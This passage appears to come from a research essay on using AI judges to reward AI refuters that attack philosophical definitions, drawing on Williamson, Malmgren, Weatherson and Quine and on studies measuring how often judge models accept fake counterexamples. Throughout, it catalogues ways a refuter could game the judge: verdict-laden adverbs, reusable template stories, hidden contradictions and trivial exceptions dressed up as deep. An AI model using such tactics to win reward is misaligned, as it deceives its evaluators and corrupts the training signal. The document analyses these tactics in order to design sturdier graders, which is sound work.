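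The rule that a small enough change doesn't matter fails when people apply it many times in a row. If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never matters, then a single grain makes a heap. Williamson thinks people apply the same rule to precise words, but stop when they know a boundary is nearby. If adulthood legally begins at 18, nobody thinks a girl one day short of her 18th birthday must already be an adult because one day is too small to matter. Vague words like "heap" have no obvious boundary, so people get no warning to stop.

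A refuter can exploit this with a chain of car sellers. The judge agrees that a seller who thinks there is a 10% chance that the engine is fine is lying when he says that it is. The refuter then argues that a seller who is one percentage point more confident is lying too, and repeats the step for each seller in the chain. By 85%, most people would say that the seller believes what he says, so by the running definition he is not lying. But a judge who has agreed to every step will say that he is, and the refuter has its counterexample. Comparing the case with a similar but clearer one may be enough, without the whole chain. Williamson calls cases that convince people without refuting anything "fool's counterexamples." A refuter does not need to know about the heuristic to produce them, as long as they earn a reward.

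With some words, a refuter could go on finding such cases indefinitely. Williamson argues that people usually judge "if A, then C" by supposing A and asking whether C then holds. This rule contradicts itself. It makes "if A, then C" equivalent to "either not A, or C" when people work out what follows from their assumptions, but to "A and C" when they work out what their assumptions rule out. Whenever A is false, the first is true and the second is false. Any definition of "if" will therefore face convincing cases against it. For example, "If Mary's lottery ticket wins, it will lose" sounds absurd, but it is almost certainly true under the "either not A, or C" definition, because her ticket almost certainly won't win. A refuter could offer this as a decisive counterexample even if the definition were correct.

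In his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2026), Williamson says philosophers should weed out such errors, as natural scientists do, instead of complicating their theories to fit them. He does not think philosophers should stop trusting their judgments altogether, since vision also relies on fallible shortcuts and people still learn a great deal by looking.

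A reader commenting on *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*, a Leiter Reports post about a review of Williamson's book, objects to this approach. The reader accepts that speakers make mistakes, but says that these usually show up as isolated lapses from competent use. If speakers follow a stable pattern, the reader argues, theorists of meaning should treat it as data to explain, not blame it on a heuristic. The reader is less sure that this applies to metaphysics, because studies of language are easier to repeat with people who have no stake in a theory.

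The objection is strong for definitions of ordinary words. If nearly everyone consistently denies that actors lie on stage, it is hard to see how they could all be wrong about the word "lie." The objection is weaker when the same people's verdicts conflict. A grader could check for conflicts by running the chain of sellers backwards, starting with an honest seller who is 99% sure and lowering his confidence one point at a time. If the judge now classifies the seller at 85% as not lying, its earlier verdict depended on the order of the steps and should not earn a reward. Without such a check, a defender could dismiss any awkward counterexample as the product of a heuristic.

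### Whether models notice the gaps

A judge model can apply the supervaluation test only if it notices that the wording leaves a case open. Rovai and Rovai tested whether models notice this in the medical texts. In each of 140 test items, they gave a model one of the texts and a description of an eye, and asked it to answer with a grade, "none" or "several." In 13 items the text assigned no grade on any reading, and in 27 it assigned more than one. A model that chose a single grade for any of these 40 items was correcting the text without saying so. One version of the prompt told the model to apply the text exactly as written, and the other told it to act as an experienced grader.

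| Model | Silent repairs out of 40, applying the text as written | Silent repairs out of 40, acting as an experienced grader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, no reasoning | 34 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with reasoning | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with reasoning | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 6 | 13 |

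Reasoning before answering reduced silent repairs in both models that could be tested with and without it, but did not eliminate them. Opus 5.5 answered "none" for all 13 items where no grade applied, and all its repairs were on items where several grades applied. When told to apply the text as written, it got 40 of the 45 items with exactly one right answer, while Sonnet 5.5 got 44. Models also handled the same gap differently. For the eye with only a fatty deposit, Qwen without reasoning chose the grade for early disease, Haiku chose the grade for no disease, and Sonnet and Opus correctly answered that no grade applied.

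If the judge in the reward loop silently repairs a definition, it gives a confident yes or no to a case that the wording leaves open, and training would teach the refuter which answer that judge tends to give. The prompt also affects how often this happens. Opus made about twice as many repairs when told to act as an experienced grader. The study is only indirect evidence about judges of philosophical definitions because it used medical texts, and each Claude model answered each item only once per prompt.

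Drucker and Mahowald describe a philosophical case in which a refuter challenged a definition of "game" with children's make-believe that has no fixed rules. Four of the five human raters said that this was not a game, and the fifth granted only that "it is plausible to say that they are." The judge, Opus 4.5, accepted the counterexample on the grounds that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all classify make-believe as "playing a game." But children can play without playing a game, so the judge may have conflated the two. The evaluation form also had no verdict for a borderline case, since its "unclear" option was for scenarios that were confusing, unrealistic or beside the point. Adding a "borderline" verdict that earns no reward would give a refuter less incentive to look for such cases.

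## Trivial and incoherent cases

A refuter can quote the defender's claim exactly, use every word in its ordinary sense, and still cheat with a fake counterexample. A fake counterexample to the running definition of lying can be as short as one sentence: "A man says something he doesn't believe, and he isn't lying."

### Writing the verdict into the story

If such a man could exist, the definition would be wrong. A judge that accepts the sentence as a case and then checks how the definition classifies the man will find a mismatch and answer yes. But the defender claims that no such man could exist, and the refuter has only denied this by describing one.

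This case breaks a rule in Malmgren's *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements* (2011). A definition connects certain properties, here lying and saying what you don't believe. A proper description of a case leaves the reader to judge whether those properties are present, so it may not state the answer or include anything that obviously implies it.

Taken literally, this rule would disqualify the actor playing Macbeth, because the story makes it clear that he doesn't believe his line. Saint-Germier, in *Getting Gettier Straight*, uses one of Gettier's stories to explain why it is harmless for the writer to stipulate that a case meets the definition, as long as the reader still has to judge whether the concept applies. The story can therefore include the actor's disbelief if it leaves the reader to decide whether he is lying.

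Refuters can also hide the verdict in an adverb. In "An uncle innocently tells his niece that the shop has run out of ice cream, though he knows it hasn't", only the word "innocently" makes the uncle seem harmless. Without it, most readers would say that he lied. A quick judge reads "innocently" as scene-setting, but a careful reader deletes every word that carries the verdict and checks whether the case still supports it.

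### One story for every definition

Suppose a hypnotist makes a man say that he is the king of France. The man doesn't believe it, but he doesn't seem to be lying. This looks like a real counterexample to the definition of lying as saying what you don't believe, and it may be one the first time a refuter uses it. But the refuter can use the same hypnotist against other definitions. If he makes a woman say "I promise to pay you", the case refutes a definition of promising, and if he makes her say "You stole my coat", it refutes a definition of accusing. The story shows only that these definitions leave out the condition that the speaker acts deliberately. The defender adds "deliberately" to each of them and learns nothing about lying in particular.

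A last-second change of mind works the same way against any definition that doesn't mention time. For example, a man begins the sentence "I have always liked your brother" without believing it, but believes it by the last word. Whether he lied depends on when a speaker has to disbelieve what he says, and the same question about timing would arise for promising or deciding.

Exact duplicates can make a counterexample look more impressive without adding anything to it. For example, a machine produces a perfect copy of a corrupt politician, including his memories, and the copy says, "I have never taken a bribe." The copy doesn't believe this, because it seems to remember the bribes, but the statement is true, since the copy is one second old. The refuter concludes that the copy said something it didn't believe without lying. The only interesting question here is whether someone can lie by saying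 something true, and an ordinary politician who falsely remembers taking a bribe would raise it just as well.

Two checks expose these templates. A reader can swap in an unrelated concept to see whether the story still works, and can remove the gadget to see whether anything is left. A judge in the simple reward loop does neither, because it sees one claim and one case at a time, so the hypnotist story looks original every time. Training would strongly favour such a story, since it earns a reward on many claims. Nobody seems to have measured how often models fall back on templates. Drucker and Mahowald told their models to write concrete, realistic scenarios, which may discourage stories about duplicating machines but not stories in which someone changes their mind. A grader could instead keep a record of past cases and reward the hypnotist story only once.

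### Stories that contradict themselves

Vera tells a traveller that the last bus has gone, but she doesn't believe it. She has just read it on the notice at the stop, which the driver writes, and she believes everything he writes. The refuter explains that Vera isn't lying, because she is only passing on what she read.

If Vera takes everything the driver writes to be true, and the driver wrote that the last bus has gone, then she believes that it has gone. But the story also says that she disbelieves it, so no one could fit the whole description. This contradiction helps the refuter because the sentence about her disbelief makes Vera fit the definition, while the sentences about the notice make her look innocent. A longer story can put more steps between the conflicting parts, such as a cousin who copied the notice and a neighbour who read it aloud.

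To catch this, a reader has to treat every sentence as true of the same person at the same moment and work out what she believes. Looking for two sentences that clash is not enough. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) planted contradictions in short stories by establishing a fact and then rewriting the later parts as if it were false. A program that compared sentences in pairs was 53% accurate, barely better than chance. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 76%, the same as the human readers. On stories averaging about 2,700 words, no model got above 61%. These models are old now, and counterexamples are usually much shorter than these stories.

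Newer results suggest that length is not the main obstacle. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models sets of rules such as "if A then B, if B then C", with nonsense names in place of the letters. Most of the models followed a chain of 128 rules almost without error. The researchers then gave all 16 models a chain of only five rules, plus a statement that denied one of its middle links. The correct answer was now "Indeterminate," but the seven models built to answer directly nearly always followed the chain and answered "True." The nine that reasoned first answered "Indeterminate" in 8–73% of cases.

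The instructions may explain part of this failure. The prompt never told the models to choose "Indeterminate" when the rules conflicted, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply everything, so "True" is defensible. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about the locations of imaginary places, with a prompt that gave them the option of pointing out an inconsistency. GPT-4o did so 15% of the time and the reasoning model o4-mini 99%. So a reasoning judge can probably catch a shallow contradiction if it is explicitly asked about contradictions, and not just whether the counterexample is valid.

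Cheap judges are a greater risk. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 1,646 texts, some of which contradicted themselves. The language model gpt-6-sol averaged 77% over its success rates on contradictory and clean texts. Guessing would give 50%. A much faster model called jev, which returns a verdict and a probability without writing anything, missed 49% of the self-contradictory documents and 81% of the contradictory chains of reasoning. It cost about a sixtieth as much, which matters to a developer who needs millions of verdicts during training.

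Refuters will also write some incoherent stories by accident, though probably not many. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had models write 2,000 long stories each and used another model to find the contradictions. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. GPT-5, the most consistent writer, made about one error per 90,000 words, so fewer than one in 400 of its 200-word cases would contain a contradiction. Counterexamples are harder to keep consistent than ordinary stories, because the writer has to describe someone who meets a definition but seems not to fall under the concept. Still, if contradictory cases became common during training, it would probably be because the judge was accepting them.

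### Stories with something missing

Tom tells his sister that he has sold the house, though he doesn't believe he has. The refuter offers this as a case of someone saying what he doesn't believe without lying. Tom isn't lying if he and his sister are rehearsing a play, but he is if he wants her to stop asking for a share of the house. The story doesn't specify his situation, so it doesn't show that he isn't lying.

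A gap in a story can look like a contradiction. Sclar and colleagues describe a model's summary of a fairy tale that left out the moment when a dragon's brothers woke him from a year-long sleep, so the dragon is asleep and then chases a prince. They call this a contradiction, but one added sentence would repair it, so strictly speaking it is a gap. Vera's story can't be repaired this way, because adding to a contradictory description doesn't remove the contradiction.

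Philosophers discovered how hard gaps are to avoid when they tried to state Gettier's argument precisely. In Malmgren's version of one of his stories, Smith sees his colleague Jones drive a Ford to work, remembers that Jones has always driven one, and infers that someone in the office owns a Ford. Someone does, but it is Brown. Thieves have taken Jones's Ford, and he now drives a rented one. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet he doesn't seem to know it. The obvious way to set out the argument is this:

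1. Someone could be in Smith's position.
2. Necessarily, anyone in Smith's position has a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. So someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.

The conclusion contradicts the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. But the second step is false, because the story leaves too much unspecified. Saint-Germier adds that Smith took LSD that morning and remembers that it has given him hallucinations and false memories before, so his belief isn't justified. Malmgren adds that Smith has separate, reliable testimony that someone in the office owns a Ford, so he does know it. Both additions are consistent with the original story.

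Williamson's solution replaces the second step with the counterfactual that if someone were in Smith's position, he would have a justified true belief without knowledge. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, only the situations most like the actual one count. People rarely take LSD before work, so that version of the story doesn't count.

Malmgren replies by supposing it turns out that your uncle Smith really is in exactly the position Gettier's story describes, but has good reason to think he is prone to hallucinating Fords. Then someone in the actual world is in Smith's position without a justified belief, so the counterfactual is false. Yet nobody would withdraw the verdict on Gettier's story on learning this, because they would say the story was never meant that way.

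Williamson answers that philosophers should withdraw their verdict if an unintended reading of the case actually occurs, and that they just dislike admitting mistakes. *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), a seminar handout on his argument, records a milder answer, that counterexamples often fail by accident and are easy to repair. Malmgren finds the first answer arbitrary. Williamson rejected the necessity version because it counted unintended readings against the verdict, but his own version also does this whenever such a reading actually occurs.

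Malmgren's own answer is that one suitable version of the story is enough, which makes the LSD and the uncle irrelevant. On this view, the judgement about Smith is only that someone *could* be in his position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis that a person could reject the usual verdict on Smith and still accept Malmgren's claim, because they think the story leaves room for some other case of justified true belief without knowledge.

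This objection matters for a grader. Malmgren was describing what people judge when they read a story in good faith, and her proposal would be far too lenient as a rule for giving rewards. Tom's story has at least one version, the rehearsal, in which he says what he doesn't believe without lying, so the refuter wins by the possibility standard. Even "a man says something he doesn't believe" would win, because the man might be an actor. In both cases the judge would have to think of the counterexample, and the refuter would get the reward.

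Saint-Germier offers a better standard, based on the linguist Stephen Levinson's rules for how people interpret what they hear. Listeners assume that anything a speaker doesn't mention is absent, and that anything described simply is typical of its kind. Readers therefore picture Smith without drugs, because those would be unusual, and without extra testimony, because the writer would have mentioned it. The same rules exclude a play or a family joke from Tom's case, so he is lying. The definition classifies him correctly, and the refuter gets no reward unless it writes the rehearsal into the story.

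A careful reader can test a counterexample for gaps by trying to add one ordinary sentence that reverses the verdict. A quick judge is more likely to fill a gap without noticing, and the refuter's explanation suggests how. *PremiseSQL* (2026) found a similar problem when models turned questions into database queries. The models silently supplied missing premises and answered as if the question were complete. Stronger instructions to look for flaws reduced this, but a larger share of the remaining errors then came from reading too much into slight evidence.

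### Strange cases that work

A far-fetched story can still be a good counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes people whose inner lives have always been exactly like ours, but whom an evil demon deceives about everything. They seem justified in believing what they do, although their beliefs are almost all false. This counts against the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. The story is much stranger than the one about the Ford, but it seems to avoid the problem of unintended readings because it specifies these people's entire inner lives. A reader can't add a forgotten memory or a tip from Brown, so the argument works even in its strict form, with "necessarily."

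Strange cases can also help test definitions of lying. Carson's cheating student is a disputed case because some philosophers insist that he does intend to deceive the dean. A stranger case avoids that dispute: two people can read each other's minds completely, and know it, and one tells the other that today is her birthday when it isn't. She can't hope to deceive anyone, so defenders of the traditional definition can't give the same reply. Readers may disagree about whether she is lying, but anyone who thinks she is has to give up the intention to deceive as a condition.

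It is unclear whether some strange cases are possible. The handout on Williamson mentions causes that work by magic spells and people who split in two. A defender may fairly question such a case, and the refuter must then argue that it is possible. But as Saint-Germier points out, a highly improbable situation need not be impossible, let alone contradictory.

Drucker and Mahowald's "unclear" verdict covered both confusing and unrealistic scenarios, which blurred this distinction. Models blur it too. The models that Sclar and colleagues tested sometimes reported magic in fairy tales as a logical error, or a character's bluff as an inconsistency in the plot. A judge that mistakes bluffs for inconsistencies would be especially bad at grading cases about lying, which require someone to say one thing and believe another. A grader that bans unrealistic cases would reject the cases with the demon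 and the mind-readers but accept Vera's, since nothing about her or her bus stop is unusual.

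## Real exceptions that no defender cares about

A woman who talks in her sleep says, "I've sold the piano." She still owns the piano and knows it, since people don't lose their beliefs when they fall asleep. She has said something she doesn't believe, so by the running definition she has lied, though she obviously hasn't.

A judge model is right to accept this counterexample, because the refuter has quoted the definition correctly and the story is coherent, realistic and easy to judge. The case meets every condition for a good counterexample except importance. As with the man under hypnosis, the defender will add "deliberately" to the definition and keep every opinion they had about lying.

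Definitions of everyday things also have exceptions like this. If a sandwich is a filling inside bread, then a bread bowl full of soup is a sandwich. When a model in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment offered a bread bowl as a counterexample to a definition of "sandwich", one rater wrote "lol cleverly includes bread bowl."

These cases are the hardest to grade, because the grader has to withhold reward from a correct answer. The refuter may also never run out of them. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, conjectures that words such as "know", "cause" and "free" have no correct definitions of the kind philosophers have looked for. If he is right, every such definition has real exceptions, and a refuter that learns to find the dullest ones will keep earning reward.

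### Cases nobody needs an answer to

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine gave one reason for ignoring some exceptions, which Raab reconstructs in *Quine on Explication* (2021). On this account, philosophers who want to replace an unclear expression with a clear one decide which uses made the old expression worth having, then look for a substitute that serves those uses. Quine called anything else that follows from the substitute a "don't-care", a term he borrowed from computer engineers.

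Quine's main example is the ordered pair. Mathematicians need pairs in which order counts, so that (Paris, Rome) differs from (Rome, Paris). They require only that if (*x*, *y*) = (*z*, *w*), then *x* = *z* and *y* = *w*. Norbert Wiener's definition, in Quine's version, identifies (*x*, *y*) with the set {{*x*}, {*y*, ∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition uses {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}} instead. Both meet this requirement, but Wiener's definition puts the empty set inside the pair of Paris and Rome, and Kuratowski's doesn't. A refuter could object to Wiener's definition that the empty set has nothing to do with two cities, but no mathematician would mind. Quine held that all such definitions are right, since they conflict "only out among the don't-cares."

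Don't-cares can also make a theory simpler. Bertrand Russell's sentence "Quadruplicity drinks procrastination" seems meaningless, but Quine was content to count it as false rather than as neither true nor false, because then a theory of sentences doesn't have to separate meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

Whether an exception matters depends on what the definition is for. A café that doesn't sell soup can use the sandwich definition for years without trouble, but a town that taxes soup and not sandwiches will have to deal with bread bowls at once. A grader can therefore ask the defender to state the definition's purpose, but should do so before the attack. A defender who states it afterward may choose a purpose that makes every awkward case irrelevant.

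Quine did not claim that a substitute has the same meaning as the expression it replaces, so his argument does not apply when someone offers the running definition as an account of what people mean by "lie". The sleep-talker counts against that account, if only slightly.

David Lewis's phrase "spoils to the victor" fits definitions of ordinary words better. As Weatherson explains it, some cases are so obscure or fantastic that people should judge them by the theory instead of by intuition. An example is the man who begins a sentence without believing it and believes it by the last word. Nobody has a firm opinion about whether he lied, so we can classify his case by whichever definition of lying does best on ordinary cases. This doesn't work for the sleep-talker, because she is an ordinary person and everyone agrees about her.

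### How much one verdict weighs

Weatherson argues that a theory can sometimes outweigh a clear verdict that nearly everyone shares. He notes, though, that in epistemology, the study of knowledge, philosophers usually reject a theory over a single case. Robert Shope's book *The Analysis of Knowing* gives dozens of examples of philosophers dropping an interesting account because it clashed with an intuition about a case.

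Philosophers treat ethical theories more gently. Utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, seems to imply that punishing an innocent person could be right. Utilitarians rarely deny that this seems wrong, but they reply that it may seem wrong without being wrong. Their opponents count the case against the theory, but few think it ends the discussion. Weatherson concludes that unless some important difference justifies the different reactions, someone is making a mistake, and he thinks it is usually the epistemologists.

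He proposes to judge a theory by four criteria:

1. It should agree with people's verdicts on cases. Strong verdicts count for more than weak ones, and a clash does less damage if the case is far-fetched or if the theorist can explain why people misjudge it.
2. It should not have unacceptable general consequences. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, would make a bad definition of a good decision. It would match many intuitions, but the best choice would then depend on how someone happened to describe the options.
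3. It should connect the concept to other concepts that matter in theories, which is why biologists define "fish" in a way that excludes whales.
4. It should be simple. Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching your head was neither voluntary nor involuntary, which fits how people talk. Paul Grice replied that it is voluntary, and that people find it odd to say so only because nothing hangs on it. His theory is simpler than Ryle's and also explains the intuition it rejects.

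The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on the first criterion because of Gettier's counterexamples. Weatherson thinks it does better than its rivals on the other three, so it might still be true, though he adds that this is "perhaps not likely". He also says that a theory may be reformist but not revolutionary. For example, the theory that you know a proposition if and only if it is true and you exist is very simple, but it conflicts with far too many verdicts.

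By these criteria the actor playing Macbeth still refutes the running definition. The verdict that he isn't lying is strong and extends to jokes, irony and novels, and defining lying with "assert" instead of "say" is hardly more complicated. But a grader would have difficulty applying the criteria. Weatherson measures simplicity by how natural a property is, meaning roughly how well it matches real divisions in the world. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, doubts that anyone could apply this measure. He compares justified true belief with true belief from a reliable source. Nobody can tell which is more natural, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out. A judge model that had to compare them would probably choose whichever theory sounded more elegant.

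Williamson takes Weatherson's suggestion seriously but asks its supporters to show which rule of thumb misleads people about Gettier's cases, that people use this rule, how it produces the usual verdict, and why "know" still refers to justified true belief and not to whatever the rule picks out. He knows of no promising attempt to do this. A grader could usefully make the same demands, since without them a defender could dismiss any counterexample as an illusion.

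Williamson also argues that the justified-true-belief theory is less simple than it looks. In one of Gettier's own examples, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, though Smith has no idea where he is. So Smith's belief is justified by his evidence about the Ford but true only because of where Brown is. Williamson reports that in simple formal models, the theory counts a person as knowing exactly the statements that amount to "A or B", where A is true and the person justifiably believes B. That is an odd, artificial category for a common word like "know" to stand for.

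### Overfitting

Scientists have a name for the mistake of fitting a theory too closely to its data: overfitting. Suppose a quantity *y* always equals *x*. Someone measures it at *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so the middle measurement is wrong by one. For any number of measurements like these, a formula with equally many adjustable coefficients can fit them all exactly. Here it is

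*y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)/4.

At *x* = 6 this formula gives 51, but the true value is 6. The best-fitting straight line, *y* = *x* + 0.2, gives 6.2, though it fits none of the five measurements exactly. It misses the middle measurement by 0.8 and each of the others by only 0.2, which shows where the error is. The complicated formula passes through all five points, so its fit doesn't reveal the error.

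Williamson compares verdicts on cases to such measurements. Even if each verdict is very likely to be right, a large collection will probably contain mistakes. If a theorist has 60 verdicts, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, there is an 84% chance that at least one is wrong. A philosopher who insists that a theory fit every verdict will end up fitting the wrong ones too.

Definitions become overfitted one clause at a time. When a counterexample shows that a definition is too broad, the defender adds a condition with "and". When a counterexample shows that it is too narrow, the defender adds an alternative with "or". Each addition tends to make the definition too narrow or too broad somewhere else, which allows another counterexample. Williamson compares this to ancient astronomers adding another circle to a planet's orbit whenever their predictions failed. He also doubts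 that such definitions could describe what people have in mind when they use a word like "know" so quickly and easily.

*Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* attributes this partly to professional incentives, because philosophers don't count added complexity against a theory. A loop that rewards every valid counterexample and requires a repair each time would create the same incentives and run much faster.

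The more errors the data contain, the less complexity a theorist should accept. Weinberg puts this as "more noise means simpler curves", and quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who makes the same point about fitting moral principles to moral intuitions. Weinberg thinks verdicts on Gettier's cases are especially noisy. People find the usual verdict less convincing if they have just read about someone with a justified but false belief. They are also fairly willing to say that a man still knows there is a pen on his desk when someone has swapped it for a nearly identical one, but not that Smith knows that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

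Weinberg notes that it is extremely rare to find even a small majority who say that someone in one of the classic cases has knowledge. His own finding that the verdict varied between cultures did not hold up when others repeated the study. He concludes only that the justified-true-belief theory remains a serious possibility.

### Fifty rounds of repair

In Drucker and Mahowald's longest experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took random turns attacking and repairing definitions for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Claude Opus 4.5 rated them from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for conciseness. Accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The definitions turned into lists of special cases, even though the models were instructed not to repair a definition by merely listing exceptions.

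The swings in Williamson's account also occurred in shorter chains where Opus 4.5 played both sides. The requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. Other conditions were stable, such as giving up resentment, which was part of the definition of forgiving in almost every chain.

Much of this apparent overfitting came from fake exceptions. Opus accepted 48% of the first counterexamples but only 9% of the last ones, so most late repairs dealt with problems that did not exist. Nobody has run the experiment with counterexamples that are all real but trivial. Drucker and Mahowald suggest another explanation, that models may treat length as a sign of quality.

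### What Gettier's cases achieved

One objection to ignoring odd exceptions is that the most famous counterexample in modern philosophy, Gettier's, is odd. It depends on a rented car and on Smith picking a city at random that happens to be where Brown is. Weinberg calls such cases "both rare and weird", since people seldom know both how someone reached a belief and what unexpected fact made it true. They matter to any theory of knowledge because they showed that a justified belief can be true by luck, yet a defender in 1963 could have dismissed them as "spoils to the victor", cases left for the best theory to decide.

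*Post-Gettier Epistemology* (2019), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of Philosophy*, admits that philosophers still have no agreed definition of knowledge, and that the exchange of definitions and counterexamples can look like a contest to knock out rival definitions. It still defends the exchange, because failed definitions push philosophers into original thinking about the concept. On this view, Gettier's refutation was valuable for the theories people built afterwards. Williamson also grants in the first chapter of his book that "counterexamples keep theorists honest".

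We can learn something even from a repair that fails. Smith reasons from the false belief that Jones owns a Ford, so an early repair required that knowledge never rest on a false belief. But suppose a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know the time, even though she hasn't consciously reasoned from anything false. The defender can answer that she was assuming the clock worked, or can look for another condition, such as a reliable source. Both replies move the discussion from the details of Smith's case to what makes evidence good.

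In one of the worse cases from the same exchange, a driver passes through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. Many philosophers assumed that he doesn't know he is seeing a barn. According to Weinberg, there is very little evidence that people in general agree. A defender who added a clause to handle the barns may therefore have fitted the definition to a mistake.

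Drucker and Mahowald found no such long-run benefit for models, though they note that human philosophers seem to improve their theories over decades. They did not have people play the same short game, so nobody knows whether people would do better at it.

### A small patch or the wrong condition

Weatherson's discussion of whales suggests a way to tell important exceptions from unimportant ones. People once counted whales as fish because living in water seemed to be what made something a fish. He argues that they could have corrected this without learning anything new about whales, by studying fish and seeing that living in water was not the most important thing fish had in common. An important exception similarly shows that a condition in the definition was standing in for a different one.

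A grader can test for this by writing the smallest patch that removes the counterexample, then changing the story's details while keeping whatever produced the verdict. If the changed story is still a counterexample after the patch, the problem probably lies in the condition itself.

| Definition | Counterexample | Smallest patch | A similar case that gets past the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is saying something you don't believe. | The sleep-talker | Add "deliberately" | None that is easy to find |
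| Lying is saying something you don't believe. | The actor | Add "except on stage" | A novelist reading her book aloud |
| A game is an activity done for fun. | The poker professional | Add "or for money" | A boy whose parents make him play chess |
| Knowledge is justified true belief. | Smith and the Ford | Add "and not inferred from anything false" | The woman with the stopped clock |

Adding "deliberately" to the definition excludes the sleep-talker and also a patient babbling under anaesthetic. The defender can still believe that lying is a mismatch between a person's words and beliefs. To exclude the actor and similar cases, the defender would need separate clauses for the stage, novels, jokes and irony. Replacing "say" with "assert" excludes them all at once, but then lying is no longer just a mismatch, since it also depends on what the speaker is doing with the words.

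Using "assert" in the definition would exclude the sleep-talker too, because people don't assert things in their sleep. She is an exception for the same reason as the actor, but the defender can exclude her by adding a single adverb, without looking for that reason. A refuter that offers her has found an exception without showing what is wrong with the definition. It should earn less than one that offers the actor, whether the grader scores a case by its centrality or by the repair it forces.

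The test works less well for concepts that may have no defining condition. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games share only a network of overlapping similarities. Weatherson takes up William Ramsey's argument that, for such concepts, it should be easy to find things that fall under the concept but lack some condition in a proposed definition, and hard to find things that meet all the conditions but don't fall under it. Wittgenstein's counterexamples to definitions of "game" are all of the first kind, while almost all the counterexamples to definitions of knowledge are of the second. A refuter can therefore go through the conditions in a definition of "game" and find a game that lacks each one. Each case would show that a condition was wrong, but cases after the second would teach the defender nothing new. A grader could notice this pattern and stop rewarding it.

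Raters agree to some extent about importance even without such a test. On Drucker and Mahowald's scale, which ran from "trivial edge case" to "reveals fundamental flaw", correlations between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.23 to 0.52, and the correlation between Opus 4.5 and the raters' consensus was 0.59. The writers of the 60 counterexamples they scored earned nothing for a high score, but a refuter in training would, so it would have a reason to make trivial exceptions sound deep. It could truthfully say that the sleep-talker exposes the definition's neglect of human agency, and a judge that only gives an overall impression might be impressed, while a judge that has to write the patch first will see that it takes one word.

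## What judge models accept, and what training teaches a critic

The tactics described so far earn a reward only if the judge accepts bad cases. Researchers have measured how often judges accept bad cases from a model that isn't rewarded for their approval, and what happens after hundreds of training steps teach the model which cases judges accept.

### Before any training

Claude Opus 4.5 attacked and repaired its own definitions of 20 concepts over repeated rounds. The concepts were ten nouns, such as "weed" and "expert", and ten verbs, such as "cheat" and "forgive". Drucker and Mahowald took 60 counterexamples from early rounds. They and three philosophy graduate students rated every case without knowing its round, and Opus rated the same cases with the same four verdicts. The humans accepted 32% of the cases on average, and Opus accepted 60%.

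Five raters each judged the same 60 cases, giving 300 judgments. Opus disagreed with 108 of them, and in 96 of those 108 it accepted a case that the rater rejected.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

Opus accepted 84 of the 96 pairs in which the rater approved the case (88%), so it rarely missed a good counterexample. But it also accepted 96 of the 204 in which the rater rejected the case, a false acceptance rate of about 47%. Raters therefore rejected about 53% of the cases Opus accepted. If Opus had been the judge in the simple reward loop, more than half of the rewards would have gone to cases that a typical rater rejected, even before the refuter had learned anything.

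These rates treat every rater as right, although the raters often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on between 57% and 78% of the cases, and on about 68% on average. If one of the five had replaced Opus as the judge, that person would have accepted about 24% of the cases that another rater rejected, half the rate for Opus, but only about 49% of the cases that another rater approved. Opus approved nearly twice as many cases as the average rater, but its approval was almost as informative. A given rater accepted 47% of the cases Opus approved and 49% of those another rater approved, compared with 32% of all cases, so a single approval from either is a very noisy reward.

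The 47% also holds only for early rounds. Opus accepted 69% of the first attacks in its chains, but only 17–30% of those in the last five of the ten rounds, when the definitions were harder to refute. If its error rates hadn't changed, it would have accepted at least 47% of the later attacks even if all of them were bad, so it must have become better at rejecting weak ones. This is only limited reassurance about training, because a refuter in training would write fewer cases like those Opus rejected and more like those it wrongly accepted.

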